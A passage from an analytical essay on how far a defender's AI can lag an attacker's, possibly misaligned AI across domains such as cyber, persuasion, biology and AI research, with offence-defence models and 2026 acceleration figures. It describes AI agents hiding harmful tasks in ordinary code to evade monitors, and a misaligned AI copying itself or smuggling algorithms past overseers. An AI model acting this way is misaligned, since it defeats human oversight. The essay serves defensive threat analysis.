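$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$$

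Plan 2 needs science (0.3), planning (0.5) and persuasion (0.9), so it works with probability

$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.135$$

The table shows what happens if the defender can reduce the attacker's chance at one step to 0.1.

| Step the defender reduces to 0.1 | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Attacker's better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.135 | 0.40 |
| Persuasion | 0.40 | 0.015 | 0.40 |
| Science | 0.40 | 0.045 | 0.40 |
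| Cyber | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Planning | 0.08 | 0.027 | 0.08 |

Persuasion is the attacker's best ability, but defending against it achieves nothing here because the attacker would use Plan 1 anyway. Reducing the attacker's cyber ability helps until the attacker switches to Plan 2. Planning is the best single step to defend because both plans depend on it.

In practice, the defender might weaken the planning step by limiting how long an AI can work without review, or by stopping its copies from communicating freely. Those limits would also slow useful work, perhaps substantially. If planning is too hard to defend, reducing cyber and persuasion together does slightly better, leaving the attacker with 0.05 on its better plan.

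This example shows a weakness in the claim about decisive domains. Planning is the only decisive domain here, because both plans need it and no single ability is enough on its own. If Plan 2 did not need planning, the two plans would have no step in common, and none of the four domains would be decisive by the definition. A defender that neglected all four for that reason would lose.

A better version of the claim is that the defender must be good enough in at least one step of every workable attack plan. It can choose whichever set of steps meets this condition with the least effort. In the original example, being good enough in planning alone would suffice, and so would being good enough in cyber and either science or persuasion. The defender could then tolerate a large lag in the other domains.

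### How good is good enough?

A defender may need more or less than parity with an attacker, depending on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour, and the defender can hold with a third of the attacker's investment.

We can turn this into a rough tolerable lag. If ability in a domain grows by a factor of *r* each month, and the defender can hold as long as the attacker is at most *b* times as strong, then

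$$T = \frac{\ln b}{\ln r}$$

In Anthropic's example, the effective scale of training grows 9-fold in a year, or about 20% a month. If strength in a domain grew at the same rate, a defender with a 3-to-1 advantage could tolerate a six-month lag. With a 3-to-1 disadvantage, *b* is one third, *T* is minus six months, and the defender would need a six-month lead. Strength may not grow in proportion to training scale, so the six-month figures are only illustrative.

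The balance also depends on how much both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show this with a model of unknown software flaws. There are *N* flaws, the attacker makes enough effort to find *A* of them, and the defender makes enough to find and fix *D*. If they search independently, the expected number that only the attacker knows is

$$E[S] = \min(N,A)\cdot\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

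The table applies this to a system with 100 flaws.

| Attacker's effort | Flaws left to the attacker if the defender's effort is equal | Flaws left if it is half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 150 | 0 | 25 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so matching the attacker's ability hardly helps the defender. When the attacker's effort is 100, a defender with equal ability leaves it no secret flaws, while a defender with half its ability leaves it 50. At 200, even the defender with half the ability is safe because it finds every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term OD-scaling for this pattern, in which growing investment first favours attack and then defence.

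The defender can become safe only if it finds flaws faster than programmers add them. AI may help find flaws, but it also writes a lot of new code. If both sides used similar AI tools and found flaws in the same order, a defender that matched the attacker's effort, at any level, would leave it no flaws to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that this overlap in discoveries would favour the defender, but they think the short-term effect of automation is unclear.

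They find the same pattern in ground invasions. Suppose an attacker can strike at ten points, needs twice the defender's force to break through at any of them, and can use only a limited force at each. Once the defender has half that maximum at every point, the line holds however large the attacking army is. Below that level, the attacker can concentrate where the line is thin. Germany did something similar in 1940, when it exploited the lack of Maginot Line fortifications along France's border with Belgium.

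Missile defence seems to work differently. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 90% of the interceptors hit, an average of one missile would get through in an attack of ten, and ten would get through in an attack of a hundred. Parity therefore protects the ship less as both sides fire more. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to stop every missile, partly because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

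Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and deception-based cyberattacks such as phishing for future work, so their paper doesn't show which pattern applies to engineered diseases or persuasion. History is a limited guide. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares fears of a badly upset balance to failed predictions that the world would collapse as oil ran out. On that analogy, costly attacks should draw more money into defence. Another argument for optimism is that death rates from conflict show no clear long-run trend, but *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that conflict deaths don't measure the balance. Even if the balance tends to recover, a single decisive attack could come before it does.

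### Defence can need different skills

A defender that is good at something else may not need to keep up in the ability the attacker uses. Designing a pathogen is largely a scientific task. Stopping one also requires people to detect it, make tests and vaccines, and deliver them.

If infections double every three days, a 30-day delay in manufacturing allows ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many infections. A defender that matched the attacker in biology could still lose if its factories were slow, while one that was months behind might cope if it had good masks, clean indoor air and an early warning system.

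Persuasion can also call for a different kind of defence. A bank doesn't have to out-argue a fraudster if it rings customers back on a known number before it sends their money. Institutions can also require several people to approve a dangerous action. If an attacker has a 50% chance of convincing each of four independent officials, it gets all four approvals 6% of the time. At 90% each, it gets them 66% of the time, so a rule that stops ordinary fraud might not stop a superhuman persuader. The officials also have to be independent, and four people who rely on the same AI adviser may all make the same mistake.

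Finding and fixing flaws first is not enough in cybersecurity, as the Firefox exploits showed. A defender could match the attacker's skill and still lose because hospitals or power companies are slow to install the fixes.

For biology, a task-based limit could therefore specify how quickly the defender must identify an unfamiliar disease, and for persuasion, how often its approval procedures must stop a persuasive impostor.

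In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes changing the balance between attack and defence by speeding up technologies that favour defence, an approach he calls "d/acc". His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of disease, more secure software, and tools that help people judge disputed claims. He argues that when defence is easy, people can protect themselves without handing power to a central authority.

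Some of these technologies appeal to a defender with a weaker AI because they work even if the attacker is more skilled. An air filter removes a virus even if nobody understands how its designer made it. Buterin makes a related point in a 2025 response to *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote in which misaligned AI takes control. Buterin objects that the leading AI's abilities grow rapidly in the scenario while everyone else's defences stay much the same.

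That objection seems fair, but d/acc doesn't guarantee that the defences will arrive in time. Some technologies also help both sides. A tool that finds software flaws for programmers to fix will find the same flaws for an attacker.

### Computing power, physical control and preparation

More computing power can make up for some lack of skill, because a weaker AI can make more attempts. In the model of software flaws, a defender whose AI was half as efficient as the attacker's could keep up by running twice as many copies. But repetition doesn't help with a flaw the AI can never recognise, and those may be the flaws a superintelligent attacker would use.

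Physical control can matter more than matching an AI's abilities. An AI needs chips and electricity, and if the people who own them can shut it down, they don't need to match its abilities and could defeat many of its plans at once. Kovenock and Roberson describe a similar idea as an infrastructure investment, which strengthens a defender equally on every battlefield. It is worthwhile when it takes fewer resources than strengthening each battlefield separately, so it becomes more attractive as the number of battlefields grows.

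People would lose much of this advantage if the attacker copied itself to machines they didn't know about. They might also hesitate to switch off a system that ran their hospitals and banks. Physical control protects the defender best if people have a tested way to manage without the AI.

Preparation lets the defender do slow work before a fast attack. The defender can make offline backups, stockpile protective equipment and train people to run power stations by hand. A defender that needed six months to strengthen a network could still be ready for an attack that lasted one night. It doesn't have to predict every detail of the attack, because a good backup is useful after many kinds of attack.

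### When the attacker chooses last

The main objection to defending only certain domains is that the attacker can look at the defences and attack in a domain that is left undefended. If the defender guards its networks closely and neglects persuasion, the attacker has a reason to use persuasion instead. A list of decisive domains would then be out of date as soon as the defender acted on it.

Today's systems show some evidence of this problem. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, describes an experiment by researchers at Imperial College London and AISI in which AI agents hid a harmful task inside ordinary programming work. An agent could spread the task over several changes to a program or wait for one change that provided good cover. No single monitor caught both kinds of attack. Combining four monitors worked best, but 47% of successful gradual attacks still escaped notice, compared with 93%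 under the weakest standard monitor.

However, the attacker can only choose among plans that could work. If the defender is weak at poetry, the attacker still can't use poetry to take control. The defender must consider every workable plan, but that is still much less than matching the attacker at everything. Steps that many plans share are valuable to defend because the attacker can't avoid them by switching between those plans.

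The defender can also make its choices harder to predict. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so German forces had to cover many possible sites. A defender could similarly vary which systems it inspects and keep some monitors secret. A Blotto player varies its allocation for the same reason, because an opponent could exploit a fixed plan. These measures may not work for long against an attacker that is better at hacking and could read the defender's plans.

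An attacker may also need time to switch domains. One that has prepared for a network attack might need months to build a laboratory or win a political following. Morris and colleagues suggest watching which AI abilities are improving fastest and strengthening the parts of society they threaten. That could let the defender respond to a switch if it notices soon enough and the attacker isn't hiding its progress.

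A sensible compromise would be to set a modest minimum in every domain that appears in a plausible attack plan and put most of the remaining effort into steps that the plans share. The minimum would keep the attacker from finding a completely undefended route, and the defender would not need parity everywhere.

Any such defence depends on a list of plans that may be incomplete. If there is a 10% chance that the list omits a plan that would work, even perfect protection against every listed plan could leave a 10% risk. A more capable attacker will probably think of plans that the defender hasn't. A lag in imagining attacks is especially dangerous because it can make the defender misjudge which of its other lags are harmless.

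## Can a lead in one domain be turned into a lead in others?

A defender can also misjudge a lag because an attacker can use one ability to acquire another. This is the strongest objection to keeping up only in selected domains, and AI research is the clearest example. An attacker who invents a better way to train models could use it to build a model that is better at breaking into a power grid. A defender might overlook this and see no need to keep up in AI research, because a better training method can't shut down a grid by itself.

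### Parity with an expiry date

Suppose the defender matches the attacker in cyber but trails in AI research, and the attacker's research lead doubles the pace of its cyber progress. After three months, the attacker has made six months' worth of progress at the old pace, while the defender has made three. The defender started with no cyber lag but now needs three more months to reach the attacker's current level.

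The time lag $L_d$ is only a month and a half, because the attacker passed the defender's present level a month and a half ago. This differs from the three-month figure because the two sides are improving at different speeds. The three-month figure is a better guide to a contest held that day, since it measures the gap in level.

If the attacker improves *k* times as fast as the defender, then *t* months after parity

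$$\text{catch-up time} = (k-1)\,t, \qquad L_d = \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)t$$

Catch-up time is how long the defender would take, at its own pace, to reach the attacker's present level. The last column of the table shows when catch-up time reaches four months, an invented limit on what the defender can tolerate.

| Attacker's speed relative to the defender's | Catch-up time after 3 months | Time lag after 3 months | Months until catch-up time reaches 4 months |
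|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.9 months | 0.7 months | 13 |
| 2 times | 3 months | 1.5 months | 4 |
| 3 times | 6 months | 2 months | 2 |
| 5 times | 12 months | 2.4 months | 1 |

At twice the speed, a defender with cyber parity on 1 October would reach its limit on 1 February. The time lag gives little warning of this, because three months after parity the lag can be at most three months, however fast the attacker improves. A lag profile therefore needs a date and an estimate of how fast each side is improving in each domain.

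### How one ability leads to another

A lead in AI research can be turned into leads in the widest range of other domains, because almost everything an AI system can do depends on how its developers built and trained it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a system able to raise its own intelligence could acquire any intellectual ability it initially lacked. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* singles out automated AI research as something that could amplify the other risks it lists, including cyber attacks and loss of control. Morris and colleagues suggest that sudden gains in coding, or in learning how to acquire new abilities, may be signs of self-improvement.

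An attacker with strong cyber ability can steal computing power, data and other people's models. Stolen computing power could help immediately, without any new research, since a higher token limit alone let GPT-5.3 Codex handle much longer cyber tasks in Lyptus's tests. The attacker can also remove a defender's lead in another domain, such as biology, by stealing a copy of the defender's model and using whichever model is better in each domain.

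Persuasion can bring in human help. An attacker that is poor at laboratory work could pay a biologist to do it, or deceive one into doing it. This help would be only as skilled and as fast as the people the attacker can recruit. A persuasive attacker might therefore reach roughly human ability in biology fairly soon, but it would need another way to go far beyond that.

Technology research can create abilities that no existing test covers, such as a new kind of weapon or a new way to spy on people. The defender would then be behind in a domain it hadn't known to list.

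### Arguments that conversion would be fast

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) bases its argument on the number of AIs more than on superhuman skill. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. AIs attacking humanity in such numbers wouldn't have to choose which ability to improve first, because some could look for software flaws while others earned money or did research. Today's numbers are much smaller. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

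Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI can surpass human knowledge in a domain very quickly. His example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go is an unusually favourable case because a computer can play millions of games and always determine the winner.

Yudkowsky also argues that the weaker side may not understand a strategy even when it can see it. Someone in the Middle Ages with the complete design of an air conditioner couldn't have worked out why cold air came out, because the design depends on physics that nobody then knew. If Yudkowsky is right, a defender could watch an attacker turn a research lead into a weapon and not recognise what the attacker was building.

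Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that if AI progress accelerates, companies with slightly different technical skill could end up with very different capabilities. Kokotajlo's early argument about short leads also suggests that a small lead could matter, though his later correction applies here too if the defender can use the same discoveries. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a field in which organisations share improvements, and finds that the field as a whole can amplify its own progress even when no single organisation could. A defender in that field would speed up along with the attacker.

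### Why conversion might be slow or partial

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* splits the AI research route into two steps. Better AI has to make research more productive, and more productive research has to produce better AI. A model may improve on general tests without improving at whatever is holding research back, and even if research becomes more productive, it may not produce better systems.

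The slow parts of the work limit how much speeding up the rest can help. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, and the steps have to follow one another, the whole process speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose the attacker's research lead makes all work done on computers ten times as fast. The two sides start level, and the defender continues at the old pace. The shares in the table are invented.

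| Domain | Share of work done on computers | Overall speed-up | Catch-up time after 3 months | Speed-up if the computer work took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 90% | 5.3 times | 13 months | 10 times |
| Laboratory science | 50% | 1.8 times | 2.5 months | 2 times |
| Persuasion | 30% | 1.4 times | 1.1 months | 1.4 times |

The same research lead sets the defender back over a year in cyber and about a month in persuasion. If the shares are anything like these, a defender that keeps up only in cyber has chosen the domain where it can lose parity fastest.

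The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the company's code, an example of Amdahl's law. This kind of bottleneck may not last, because AI can learn to check code too. Physical delays, such as waiting for cells to grow or for a factory to produce parts, are harder to avoid, so an attacker that designs a new weapon in an afternoon may still need months to make it.

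Experiments are a bottleneck within AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. An attacker with ten times as many ideas and the same number of chips could not test most of them. It could gain something by choosing better experiments or by running each one with less computing power. Morris and colleagues point out that a model unusually good at scheduling experiments and optimising code could increase the computing power available for research without new hardware.

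Research also needs several skills at once. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI agents may lack "taste", the judgement about which ideas are worth trying. Faster coding helps a great deal if coding was the slowest part of the research, but much less if researchers mostly lacked good ideas. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that found engineering to be the main bottleneck in machine learning research, which suggests that a lead in coding is a good starting point for gaining leads in other domains. Those gains may stop once engineering is no longer the bottleneck.

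### Narrow gains and broad ones

Cunningham and colleagues also model conversion between kinds of ability. They separate narrow abilities, which help a system find better algorithms, from broad abilities, which help it do economically useful work. Because the feedback loop needs only narrow abilities, a system could keep getting faster at improving its own algorithms without a similar acceleration in its broad abilities, which may depend on data that better algorithms can't supply.

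They expect a narrow acceleration before a broad one, mostly in tasks that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. A narrow acceleration could still become broad. For example, a narrow system might discover a way to learn from very few examples, which could then quickly improve its abilities in other domains.

They also expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. However good AI gets at that process, training can't become more than twice as efficient until the other process improves too. For the defender, a growth spurt means a lag could open quickly and then stop growing for a while.

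Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives a different reason to expect a lead to convert only partly. He describes advanced AI as a collection of separate services, each built for a limited task. A service that designs algorithms could not persuade people or break into networks. Someone would have to use its algorithms to build services for those tasks, and the defender might be able to do the same.

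Drexler's picture fits today's products less well, since one general-purpose model can write code, argue about politics and look for security flaws. Still, it suggests a safeguard, which is for people to control the computers used for training. A misaligned research system would then have to get its new algorithm past them before it could use it to improve hacking. It might get past them by hiding something in work that looks useful.

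### What Anthropic's figures show

The most detailed evidence on conversion comes from one company, Anthropic, and mostly concerns the step from AI research to general capability. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

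Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of it reached AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 1% in March, so nearly all of the rise happened over about five months.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the tasks Claude now leads used to take 26% of the time and now took none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if supervising Claude takes a long time.

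Counting code has a similar limitation. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated what this implied for research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model gives an increase in research output of about

$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

All the models METR tried gave more than a twofold increase in what a researcher gets done, assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. AI progress would speed up by less if experiments or computing power were the constraint.

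A METR report of 5 November 2026 measured the pace of progress more directly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

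If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, it raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. After three months, a defender that started level and stayed at the old pace would need about two more months to reach the point the leader had already reached. The hypothetical doubling is therefore not far from what may already be happening inside one company, at least for general capability.

According to Diario Popular, METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR's overall range for the acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times.

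Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said that it was hard to tell by how much and that publishing the causes could help others go faster. If he is right that this information could help others, a defender that learned the attacker's research methods could partly catch up.

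### Twelve times the productivity, twice the progress

Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, while the index rose only about twice as fast. Some of this difference is probably exaggeration. METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and framing, and noted how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Timing also explains some of the difference, since a model that staff used in October can't have sped up their work the previous winter. But some of the productivity gain may not have led to faster progress because researchers had to wait for slow experiments. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, although it wasn't confident about this.

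A related question is whether the acceleration can keep itself going without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain by the spring of 2026. Taking that at face value, each point was worth

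$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

which is below the threshold. The newer survey might change the answer. Staff reported twice the gain with the latest internal model that they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Five points at 15% each would also double productivity, so if the new model is less than five points above Mythos 5, the reported gain exceeds the threshold. This is weak evidence, because it relies on informal polls, and how productive people feel is not the same as how much research gets done.

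The defender could lose parity even if AI progress stays below the threshold where it amplifies itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that progress can be rapid without reaching that threshold. If an attacker doubled its pace once and never accelerated again, its lead over a defender still moving at the original pace would grow by three months' worth of progress every three months.

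### From general capability to particular domains

None of these figures show how much of Anthropic's faster progress carried over to cyber, persuasion or biology. There is a hint that gains in AI research carried over to cyber, because Mythos Preview's jump on Epoch's cyber index came during the faster period. But Anthropic may simply have trained the model more heavily on cyber tasks.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One advance in AI research therefore improved several measures at once. The researchers behind it were mostly human, but an attacker that found the next such advance could expect similarly broad gains.

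Which domains improve also depends on what the developer works on. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, and the share was 12% for research done by AI. A defender with excellent research ability could still fall behind in cyber defence if its developers used that ability for other products, while an attacker could concentrate on whatever it needed most.

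AI research and development has the widest effect on the other domains, but outsiders measure it badly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how far AI is speeding up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the available information as patchy and almost entirely voluntary. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking other measures, such as capital's share of research spending and whether AI speeds up capabilities work more than safety work. Until developers publish such figures, a defender may be able to estimate its cyber lag precisely but only guess how long that estimate will stay true.

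### Domains nobody listed

A profile covers only what someone thought to test. A comparison of the world's navies in 1900 would not have included aircraft, yet aircraft were sinking battleships by the 1940s.

Longer lists of activities or skills help only up to a point. Morris and colleagues mention two that researchers use to build profiles, one with 232 work activities and one with about 14,000 skills, but both cover only work that people do. A profile based on human mental abilities has the same limit, and Morris and colleagues warn that it may overlook important skills that people don't have. Their method also needs a human average for comparison, which is a problem for tasks that no human can do.

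Occupational surveys don't include coordinating thousands of copies of oneself, because no person has ever done it, but this skill could matter a great deal in a conflict between AI systems. Anthropic's 30,000 agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and its monitor blocked about one in 47,000. That rate doesn't measure how well the agents could have worked together against the monitor.

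Nobody can calculate a time lag in a domain that has no tests, so the overall lag is probably the best available guess there. A single number is useful for this purpose, even though it hides differences between tested domains. The guess needs a wide margin of error. If we assume the invented 5-point spread in specific strengths and a frontier that gains 15 index points a year, a defender six months behind overall has about a one-in-ten chance of being more than 13 months behind in any particular untested domain.
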